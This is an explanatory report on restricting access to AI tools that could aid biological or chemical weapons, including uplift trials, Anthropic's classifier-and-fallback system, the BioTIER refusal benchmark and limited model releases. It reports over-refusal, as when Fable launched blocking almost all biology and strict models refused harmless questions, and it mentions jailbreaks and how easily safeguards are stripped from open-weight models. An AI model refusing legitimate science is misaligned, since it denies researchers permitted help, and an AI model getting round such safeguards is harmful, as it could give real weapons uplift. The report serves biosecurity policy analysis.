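# Restricting access to AI tools that could help make biological or chemical weapons

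## What the controls would restrict and who could apply them

Access controls on AI tools for biology and chemistry are rules and technical measures that determine who may use a tool and what they may do with it. They exist because some tools that help people find medicines could also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Biologists call work that can serve both purposes dual-use. A blanket ban would prevent a great deal of good research, and giving everyone access carries a risk that nobody can yet measure well.

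Developers, hosts, suppliers and governments can all apply the controls. Developers train models and decide how to release them. Hosts are platforms that store models for download or run them for users. Suppliers provide the synthetic DNA, laboratory work, equipment or chemicals needed to carry out a design. Governments support these controls through licences, export controls and lists of restricted buyers.

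All of them aim to limit uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI tool than without it, for example with internet search alone. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to a reader who owns the textbook, even if the output looks alarming. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the US research institute RAND, warned in a podcast from RAND (2026) that, besides uplift, AI could help someone get round the checks on materials and could help design biological agents that do not occur in nature.

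### General models and biological AI tools

A general model is a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in many subjects. In biology, it explains concepts, finds literature, drafts experiment plans and helps work out why experiments failed. A biological AI tool, also called a biological design tool, learns from biological data such as protein or genome sequences and predicts or designs molecules. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former US policymakers, made a similar distinction in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. It said that language models can give technical guidance, while design tools can propose new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism.

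Controlling access to a general model differs from controlling access to a biological AI tool. People write requests to a general model in ordinary language, and those requests often reveal something about their purpose. A biological AI tool takes in a sequence or structure and returns another, and neither reveals the user's purpose. A novice can use a general model right away, whereas a biological AI tool is mostly useful to people who already know what to ask of it and how to test the result.

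AI agents, general models that carry out many steps and operate other software, are narrowing that difference. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how agents may increasingly run several biological AI tools in one workflow, from planning to laboratory automation. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a mild example from August, when Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing a drug. Anthropic does not offer protein design to general users of its most capable model.

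### From a design to a test tube

Suppose a small company wants a protein that attaches to a molecule on the surface of tumour cells. Its staff discuss the target with a general model and run a biological AI tool that proposes candidates. They then order DNA that encodes the best ones and pay an outside laboratory to make the proteins and measure how well they bind.

If the company uses the model through an API, the model stays on the developer's or host's computers and the company's staff send requests to it. The developer sees the account, every request and every answer, but not what happens later in the laboratory. It can refuse a request, often with the help of a classifier (a separate program that flags dangerous subjects), or close the account.

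A host that runs the tool for its users sees about as much as a developer would. A host that offers the tool as a download sees only which account downloaded it. It can ask users to apply first, or remove the file, but it can't see what they later design on their own machines.

The DNA supplier sees the sequence, the customer and the delivery address. It can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, verify who the buyer is and whether their purpose is legitimate (a know-your-customer check), and decline the order. The laboratory sees the instructions and the material, and can also decline the work.

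Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, point out that DNA suppliers and regulators cannot easily tell a sequence designed with safe aims from one engineered to do harm. They propose a cryptographically signed, tamper-evident record of a design's history across different tools, which customers could submit to the DNA supplier. They say the technology exists. The harder obstacles are that no institution runs such a shared system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few bodies have the capacity to review the records. A signed history would also establish only where a design came from, not what the designer intended.

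Suppliers of chemicals have even less information about what a buyer intends. A firm that sells a precursor, a chemical used to make another chemical, sees a name, a quantity and a destination. If the precursor has large civilian uses, the firm cannot tell from the chemical itself what the buyer plans to do with it.

### Forms of access, and which of them a developer can withdraw

How the developer releases a model determines how much of this chain anyone can still control. The key decision is whether to release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run and change the model without the developer.

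| Form of access | What the user holds | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A copy of the model, open to anyone to download | Withhold the next version |
| Weights on request | A copy, once the developer has approved an application | Enforce the licence terms, if it learns of a breach |
| API access | An account | Log and screen use, tighten the safeguards, close the account |

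A developer can cut off access to a model only if users reach it through an API. Once users have the weights, they can copy them and run them on their own hardware, whatever the developer later decides. Closing an API account stops further queries from it, but the user keeps any answers already saved.

Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models. In an interview with RAND, she said that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. In their favor, she said that they support open research and let people deploy a model without depending on another company. She didn't consider API access secure either, since users get around hosted models' safeguards too.

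Much of the biological AI that pharmaceutical companies build is proprietary and so already restricted, Guerra told Axios. She is more concerned about tools and data from universities and research institutes, which customarily publish them. She favors managed access, in which users must pass checks before getting a tool, and riskier tools require stricter checks. Human genome data are a precedent, since researchers can obtain them under conditions that protect privacy.

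### What the evidence says about uplift

The value of these restrictions depends on how much the tools would help someone make a weapon. By early 2025, general models had begun to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as a researcher on the laboratory trial that followed recalled in a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Nobody knew then whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

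*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer would have received.

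The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance (P = 0.759). The group with models had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The group with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

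The team then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as high with language models as without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and slight hindrance, and it makes a fivefold effect on a single task hard to believe, at least for these models and users. Because the team chose this analysis after seeing the results, it suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one.

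The headline result is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the outcome. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% and 27% from that study. Both the researchers running the trial and the forecasters had underestimated how hard the work was. With so few completions in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

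Novices did far better on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without models. Accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them. The usually quoted figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, though the study's abstract and a September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), both present it as how many times more accurate the novices became. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, and novices with models still failed most of the time.

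Participants with language models nonetheless outscored experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no language model and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About nine in ten participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. On one task set, for which the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, the group with models scored 0.534, against 0.582 for the group without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper provided the help that participants would otherwise have got from the models, though a mistake in the task's instructions makes the comparison less reliable.

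The two results are compatible because the computer study required only correct answers, while participants in the laboratory study also had to keep cells alive and free of contamination. Novices in the computer study could often answer correctly by deferring to a model that was better at the test than they were, and models working alone frequently beat the people using them. In the laboratory study, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Novices there also struggled to notice model errors, which were common in the DNA assembly task.

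Neither study settles the question for today's AI, because the models they tested are now more than a year old. The September review still presents the two together as its evidence on novices. Neither study tested trained people using biological AI tools, which is the source of much of the worry about new designs.

### Whom the controls could stop

*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Attacks evidently require more than skill, which is a good reason to doubt that a small uplift from AI would produce many of them. Uplift would still matter for the rare person who wants to carry out an attack but lacks the skill. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions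 five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. People conceal their location for many reasons, so these cases are grounds for checking users but don't prove that any of them planned an attack. The article, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools let moderately skilled people do some expert design work, but that nobody can manufacture a virus without access to the biology supply chain.

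In an August 2026 report led by Guerra, RAND sorted possible attackers by their resources. A lone individual with little money or training may fail if developers and suppliers cut off information and materials. State programmes and well-funded groups can train their own staff and find other routes, so a refusal at most delays them. Making an attack more expensive, or increasing the chance of getting caught, may discourage them where refusal does not.

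The report therefore recommends nine measures, of which access controls make up fewer than half:

- Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of products and customers for the biological materials that a weapon would require.
- Two detect misuse, through real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and through the sharing of warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.
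- Three deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks.

RAND pairs denial with detection because a capable actor can get past any single refusal, and the attempt leaves traces. The report's key findings, published in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, describe someone who tries several models, approaches several DNA companies and buys materials from separate vendors. Each provider sees one ambiguous request. Only someone who can combine the requests would see the pattern, and no body that does this exists at the scale RAND has in mind. Such a body would also hold a good deal of information about honest researchers, a drawback that any design would have to take into account.

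### The problem of diffuse supply

The person in RAND's example is exploiting a diffuse supply, meaning one with many interchangeable sources, so closing one leaves the others open. A control that works well at each source can then be much weaker overall. Suppose ten companies sell the same thing, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous order. A buyer who can try only one company succeeds 10% of the time, but a buyer who can try all ten finds a willing seller about 65% of the time. If the other nine companies learned of the first refusal and also refused, the buyer's chance of success would fall back to 10%.

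Real suppliers are not independent, and some are much laxer than others. This makes matters worse, because a buyer can look for the lax ones. Open weights are the extreme case, since every downloaded copy is a source and none of the holders needs to approve anything. RAND also found that several of its nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names parties to whom exports of specified US items require a licence. The US government can add a trader in ordinary industrial chemicals to this list, but a buyer can place the same order with another trader.

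## Limits on biology in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-Rosalind

Anthropic and OpenAI host their models, and they use that control to give some users more help with biology than others. The public gets a cautious version, and scientists each company has vetted can get a more permissive one.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is the public version, and Claude Mythos 5 is a version with some safeguards lifted that only approved users can access. Apart from a suspension that month under US export controls, Anthropic has kept this arrangement, including for versions 5.1 and 5.2.

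### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 covers models that could help experts and could lead to new kinds of weapon. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, could plausibly help people with basic training pursue known weapons, so it added safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2.

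Fable 5 is harder to place on the scale. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and points to states that probably run weapons programmes. That sounds close to CB-2. Yet Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says that even the more capable Mythos 5.1 falls short of the next tier. Anthropic is therefore restricting most research biology as a precaution, before its models reach that tier under its own rules.

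The judgment rests on tests by expert red-teamers (people who try to get harmful help out of a model), automated evaluations, and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination*, objects that much of this evidence is subjective. It also points out that Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Finally, it asks Anthropic to give the model more computing time in the tests, which could raise its scores, or explain why the present amount is enough.

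In autumn 2026, the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could carry out the missing check. It would need access to the models with their safeguards off, because a test of the public versions would mostly measure the safeguards.

### What happens to a biology question

A classifier checks whether a question sent to Fable, or the answer, falls within a restricted subject. If either does, the system passes the question to a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series instead and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The substitute was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August.

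To build the classifier, Anthropic writes rules about which content to restrict, generates training examples from them, and trains a small model on those examples. The rules cover clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks requests close to these categories that are very probably harmless. A wider margin catches more disguised requests but inconveniences more legitimate users.

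The substitute model, Opus 4.8, also has safeguards. In tests by Marshall and colleagues, it refused about 95% of the questions that a model should not answer for the general public. If an attacker triggers the fallback, the weaker model will therefore probably refuse as well, but it may also refuse a virologist with a legitimate question.

Anthropic used to restrict much less. In 2025, when it first applied stricter safeguards to a Claude model, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the aim was to block only the most pernicious misuses. At the June launch, Anthropic said it now restricted more because it had grown worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models on one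 step in designing gene therapies, without any training for the task.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out all universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that let a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards. It says it aims to make these techniques slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

### The complaints of June and the August revision

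pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers within days of the launch, once they learned that Anthropic's model rerouted questions about biological and chemical research. Anthropic had advertised the model partly on its value for drug discovery, which probably made the backlash worse. Later, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of such interventions.

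Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers sessions on every subject, and most people who use Claude to write software never mention biology, so it would have stayed high even if Fable had turned away every biologist.

In its August post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A narrower classifier would have taken more research, and waiting for it would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Launching without it let programmers use the model on time but gave people with biology questions worse answers.

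Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to specify which harmless uses to allow, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable now helps people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus. Anthropic said Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

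In August Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology fallbacks in general, but in September it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description fits the change better, since the professional subjects remained restricted. Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for the revised classifier, the share of harmful requests that get past it. It said only that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. A developer can reduce false alarms by making a classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or by raising the threshold for flagging requests and accepting more misses. Anthropic says it did the former, but outsiders cannot confirm this from a fall in fallbacks alone.

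### Why false alarms outnumber true ones

Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. In a hypothetical case, a developer receives one million biology requests, of which ten are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The classifier would flag about 10,000 harmless requests and about ten malicious ones.

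- Of the ten malicious requests, it catches 9.9 on average.
- Of the 999,990 harmless requests, it flags about 10,000.

There are then about a thousand false alarms for each true one, so a flag is weak evidence about the person who triggered it. The system would be unworkable if an analyst had to read every flagged request or if each flag closed an account. A fallback only makes the user's answer somewhat worse, which is why Anthropic can run a classifier this broad.

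Vetting users can reduce the number of false alarms because some users get far more of them than others. Suppose that professional biologists send 100,000 of the million requests. Their work most resembles an attacker's, so they receive 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. The developer checks who they are and moves them to a looser classifier, which wrongly flags 0.5% of their requests, or 500. Everyone else stays on the strict classifier and still receives 2,000 false alarms, so the total falls from 10,000 to 2,500.

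If no malicious user passes the checks, the strict classifier still screens all ten malicious requests, so the developer gives up no protection. But one of the ten might come from someone who did pass, perhaps a trusted employee of a respectable institute, and the looser classifier might catch only half of such requests.

| Hypothetical result per million requests | Strict classifier for everyone | Looser classifier for vetted users, one malicious request among them |
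|---|---|---|
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 2,500 |
| Malicious requests caught, out of ten | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Malicious requests missed, out of ten | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| False alarms per true alarm | About 1,000 | About 270 |

Vetting here removes three quarters of the false alarms but makes misses, which start out very rare, about six times as common. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how often the wrong person passes the checks. No developer has published that rate, and it would be hard to measure because impostors who pass don't report it.

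The calculation also treats each request separately, though real misuse can be spread across many. A user who asks forty questions gives the classifier forty chances to detect misuse, but it may have none if the user has split the project into pieces that each look innocent. This has led to interest in judging the user as well as the request. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that current systems cannot reliably determine whether a particular biological output is dangerous, so providers should ask whether they trust the person producing it. It models this approach on anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks verify a customer's identity and then monitor how the customer behaves.

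Anthropic's bans on users who had hidden their locations show that account information can help identify suspicious use. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal for virus research, which could have been legitimate. Anthropic couldn't establish what the researchers intended. It closed the accounts because they had combined sensitive work with efforts to conceal it, which no classifier could have detected from the text of the proposal.

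### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Scientists who need more than Fable allows can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government. Approved users get Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and development. All other safeguards stay on, so a biologist who joins does not get unrestricted help with hacking. The program also offers more permissive versions of Opus and Sonnet.

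Access opened slowly. In June Anthropic promised access for a small number of researchers within weeks. On 27 August it announced that it had enrolled the first participants and that everyone else in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus-class models. On 1 September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. On the product page for the latest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life sciences researchers to apply.

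The programme is for vetted life sciences professionals and organisations whose work the normal safeguards obstruct. Neither the September announcement nor the product page lists the documents an applicant must provide or the reasons Anthropic would reject an application.

By default, Anthropic keeps users' prompts to Mythos and the model's responses for 30 days to help it find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Under its retention rules, it then deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic also keeps a log, which reviewers can't alter, of every time a person views the data. At the June launch, it promised not to train new models on the data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, these policies also apply to customers who use Mythos through other companies'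 cloud platforms.

Drug companies may be reluctant to leave unpublished research with an AI developer for thirty days. To address this, Anthropic planned to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. The customer stores the requests and answers on its own cloud infrastructure, where automated monitoring runs. The customer also does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but it means that the employer is the first to judge an employee whose requests look suspicious. The employer may know that person best, but may also have the most to lose from a scandal.

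### OpenAI's programmes and Google DeepMind's safeguards

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. Anthropic sells one model with two levels of safeguards, while OpenAI offers vetted organisations wider use of its ordinary models and directs those doing frontier research to GPT-Rosalind, which it considers one of its most capable models for biology. Researchers and public health teams can apply through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* to use GPT-Rosalind for free for defensive work such as disease surveillance and developing countermeasures.

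An older route, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, serves selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use. Its models give approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block anything associated with making weapons.

OpenAI discloses more than Anthropic about what it asks of applicants. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the application form and the contract for its ordinary models. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, belong to an organisation, have authority to apply on its behalf, and describe research that fits its mission. Approved purposes range from drug and vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, reviews who has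 access, and has named a person to watch for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised use.

These conditions leave much of the checking to the customer. A large pharmaceutical company already has a security department and can meet them quickly. A five-person start-up may have to create the procedures first, and a researcher without an institution can't qualify. The conditions also depend on honest answers, although OpenAI can demand further evidence and treats a false statement as a breach of contract.

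Google DeepMind classifies its models under its own Frontier Safety Framework. According to Marshall and colleagues' summary of the company's reports, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fall below the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro reached a lower alert threshold, and Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards to both models. Repeated tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro showed that those safeguards changed a great deal within weeks in 2026.

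### BioTIER's test of 52 models

Each company draws its own line between safe and dangerous biology. Marshall and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the BioTIER benchmark to compare those lines with one that experts had agreed on. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, and other experts reviewed each one three times. The questions fall into three sets.

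| Set | Content | Who should get an answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very small body of the most dangerous practical knowledge | Nobody, except specially vetted biosecurity evaluators | 249 |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers | 149 |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone | 144 |

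The team put every question ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. It tested how models treat an unverified user, so the correct response was to refuse questions from both dangerous sets and answer those from the harmless one. A jury of three other models decided whether each response contained the requested information.

The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous questions. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%, OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and no open-weight model reached 50%. But one subject, which the team doesn't name for safety reasons, accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous questions that each of the four best models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that subject.

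The strictest models also refused harmless questions most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while most models answered more than 98%. Their mistakes clustered in questions close to dangerous subjects, and general biology was much less affected. BioTIER, an outside test, measured the same safety margin that annoyed Fable's users. It did not test Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so it can't show whether the August revision worked.

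The trade-off between the two kinds of error can change over time. When the team retested four models on 2 July, after a first run in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no change in its answers to harmless ones. None of its refusals in May came from a filter outside the model, but nearly all of them did in July. Over the same period, the refusal rate for dangerous questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady. A regulator who approved a hosted model based on one test could be relying on safeguards that the developer had since changed.

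BioTIER also measures how many dangerous questions an attacker could get answered by using several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions in most attempts. Adding five more models raised the total to only 388, so an attacker would gain little from trying them. The four leading closed models in July together answered only about 60% of the dangerous questions, and Opus 4.8 answered none that the other three all refused.

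These figures overstate the help available. The jury checked whether a response contained the requested information, not whether it was correct, and a weak model can give confident but wrong answers about laboratory work. The questions were also direct and asked one at a time, so the test does not cover long projects or determined attempts to get around a refusal. Anthropic can still withhold mostly the ability Fable has beyond that of more permissive models. That extra ability is valuable while Fable is well ahead, but it shrinks as the other models improve.

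### Who decides which scientists get access

Two private companies currently decide which scientists can use the best models, and they have an obvious interest in those decisions. Anthropic used Mythos to help produce its August protein designs, according to *Claude accelerates protein design*, while it kept nearly all outside biologists from using that model for their own research. In tests of Mythos 5.1, nearly half the designed proteins attached to their targets, compared with a usual 10–15%.

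Anthropic is also becoming a biology company. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, it has built a laboratory near San Francisco, bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, and announced plans for preclinical work on neglected diseases. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a small drug company that applies for Mythos may be asking a future competitor for permission, and by default it leaves that competitor a 30-day record of its questions. Anthropic's promise to use the record only for safety addresses the concern about the record, but Anthropic would still be deciding whether a possible competitor gets access.

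The excluded scientists still have strong tools. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and nonprofit laboratories, though biologists and chemists who took them were limited to Opus. How much they lose depends on the task. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on one protein design test, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. That put Opus, nominally the weaker series, ahead of Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of a few weeks earlier, which had scored 79.1%. The public version of Opus has its safeguards on, however, so users who trigger them will get less than the score suggests.

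This also limits how long a fallback can work. Sending a dangerous question to a weaker model makes sense only while that model is too weak to help much. Once it can, the developer must rely on that model's own safeguards and vet its users too. Anthropic's programme already covers Opus and Sonnet.

The US government's role in the programme gives the choice some public authority. It also tied access to nationality, at least at the start, when only US organisations could enter. In early September, a vaccine researcher in Brazil had no way to get access to Mythos, however good her credentials.

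None of this makes open access the better policy. If Anthropic is right about the uplift, a developer that can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker by their questions has to check who they are or refuse both. The objection applies more strongly to how the companies decide whom to admit. OpenAI's terms let it suspend or end access at its sole discretion without a refund, and they contain no appeal procedure. Anthropic hasn't explained in its announcements what would lead it to reject an applicant. The companies could answer much of the complaint by publishing their criteria, giving written reasons for refusals, allowing appeals to someone outside the company, and keeping the staff who run their drug projects out of admission decisions. Detailed criteria would also show an impostor what to prepare, which is a reason to keep some of the checks private, but not a reason to refuse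 an honest laboratory without explanation.

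## Partial release of AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2

Anthropic and OpenAI can revise their safeguards because they host their models. Most developers of biological AI tools publish their work, and those who release the weights lose that ability. Three prominent developers limited what they released. Google DeepMind at first withheld the weights of AlphaFold 3, then gave them to academics on request. EvolutionaryScale, a US start-up, released a small version of its protein model ESM3 and kept the larger versions behind an API. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute in California, published the weights of its genome model Evo 2 but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

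### AlphaFold 3 and the models that followed it

Google DeepMind and its drug discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) explains that the model predicts the shapes of proteins, DNA and other molecules, and how they fit together. The companies described their method in *Nature* but didn't release the code or the weights. According to Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, outsiders had to use a web server open only to non-commercial users. A scientist could submit molecules and get back a predicted structure, but couldn't examine or adapt the model.

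Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reproduces a *Nature* news report, says DeepMind thought the server struck the right balance between research access and its commercial interests, since Isomorphic was using the model to find drugs. Scientists objected that nobody could reproduce the results, and DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months.

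Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download it for non-commercial use, but the weights required an application. Goddard (2024) told a mailing list in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two to three days. The terms, which The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes, allow non-commercial use by universities, non-profits, research institutes, government bodies and similar organisations. They cover the model's predictions as well as its weights, so a drug company can't ask a university to run the model for it. The terms sort applicants by employer, so a university biologist who intended harm could meet them even though a drug company with good intentions could not.

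Companies had alternatives to AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, a US start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, two months before DeepMind released any weights. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, within days of DeepMind's release, and Boltz-2 in June 2025. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* notes that the licence for Boltz-1 lets anyone use the code and weights, even for profit. If these substitutes were good enough, DeepMind's restrictions kept determined outsiders from using such a model for four to six months.

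Boltz-1 and Chai-1 came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy but did not equal it. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR* compares the three 2024 models on antibodies and T-cell receptors, the molecules the immune system uses to recognise its targets. When each model produced 100 predicted structures per case, AlphaFold 3 generally beat the other two. On a separate benchmark, FoldBench, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the others.

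Papers disagree on how Boltz-2 compares with AlphaFold 3. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places it slightly below AlphaFold 3. A review, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, says that open models have surpassed AlphaFold 3 in several respects and that Boltz-2 brought a notable improvement on antibodies. Open models probably came close to AlphaFold 3 within six months and closer still within about a year, while AlphaFold 3 kept an advantage on some antibody problems. That advantage could matter a good deal to a company designing an antibody drug, but a restriction meant to keep a dangerous ability from everyone without access would achieve little if open models came this close.

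The restriction on AlphaFold 3 was short-lived because DeepMind withheld the trained model but published the method. Chai-1 and Boltz-1 both follow the architecture in the *Nature* paper, and the Protein Data Bank, the main collection of protein structures, is public. The restriction also encouraged competitors to build substitutes, because drug companies wanted a model they could use legally. A developer that wants a restriction to last would have to withhold the method or the data too, and reviewers and other scientists would object to that even more strongly.

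### Missing viruses in ESM3 and Evo 2

EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in June 2024. Users can specify some of a protein's sequence, structure and function, and the model proposes the rest. The developers used it to make a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one.

The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. EvolutionaryScale released the weights of a version with 1.4 billion, which users could run and modify privately, and offered larger versions, including the full-size model, only through its API. It also removed certain sequences belonging to viruses and other pathogens from the open version's training data, so that version learned less about viruses.

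This arrangement puts the strictest limits on the downloadable version, which nobody can recall once it is released. It also burdens people who study viruses for good reasons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus-related tests. The downloadable version would therefore be less useful to a vaccine designer than to a scientist who designs industrial enzymes.

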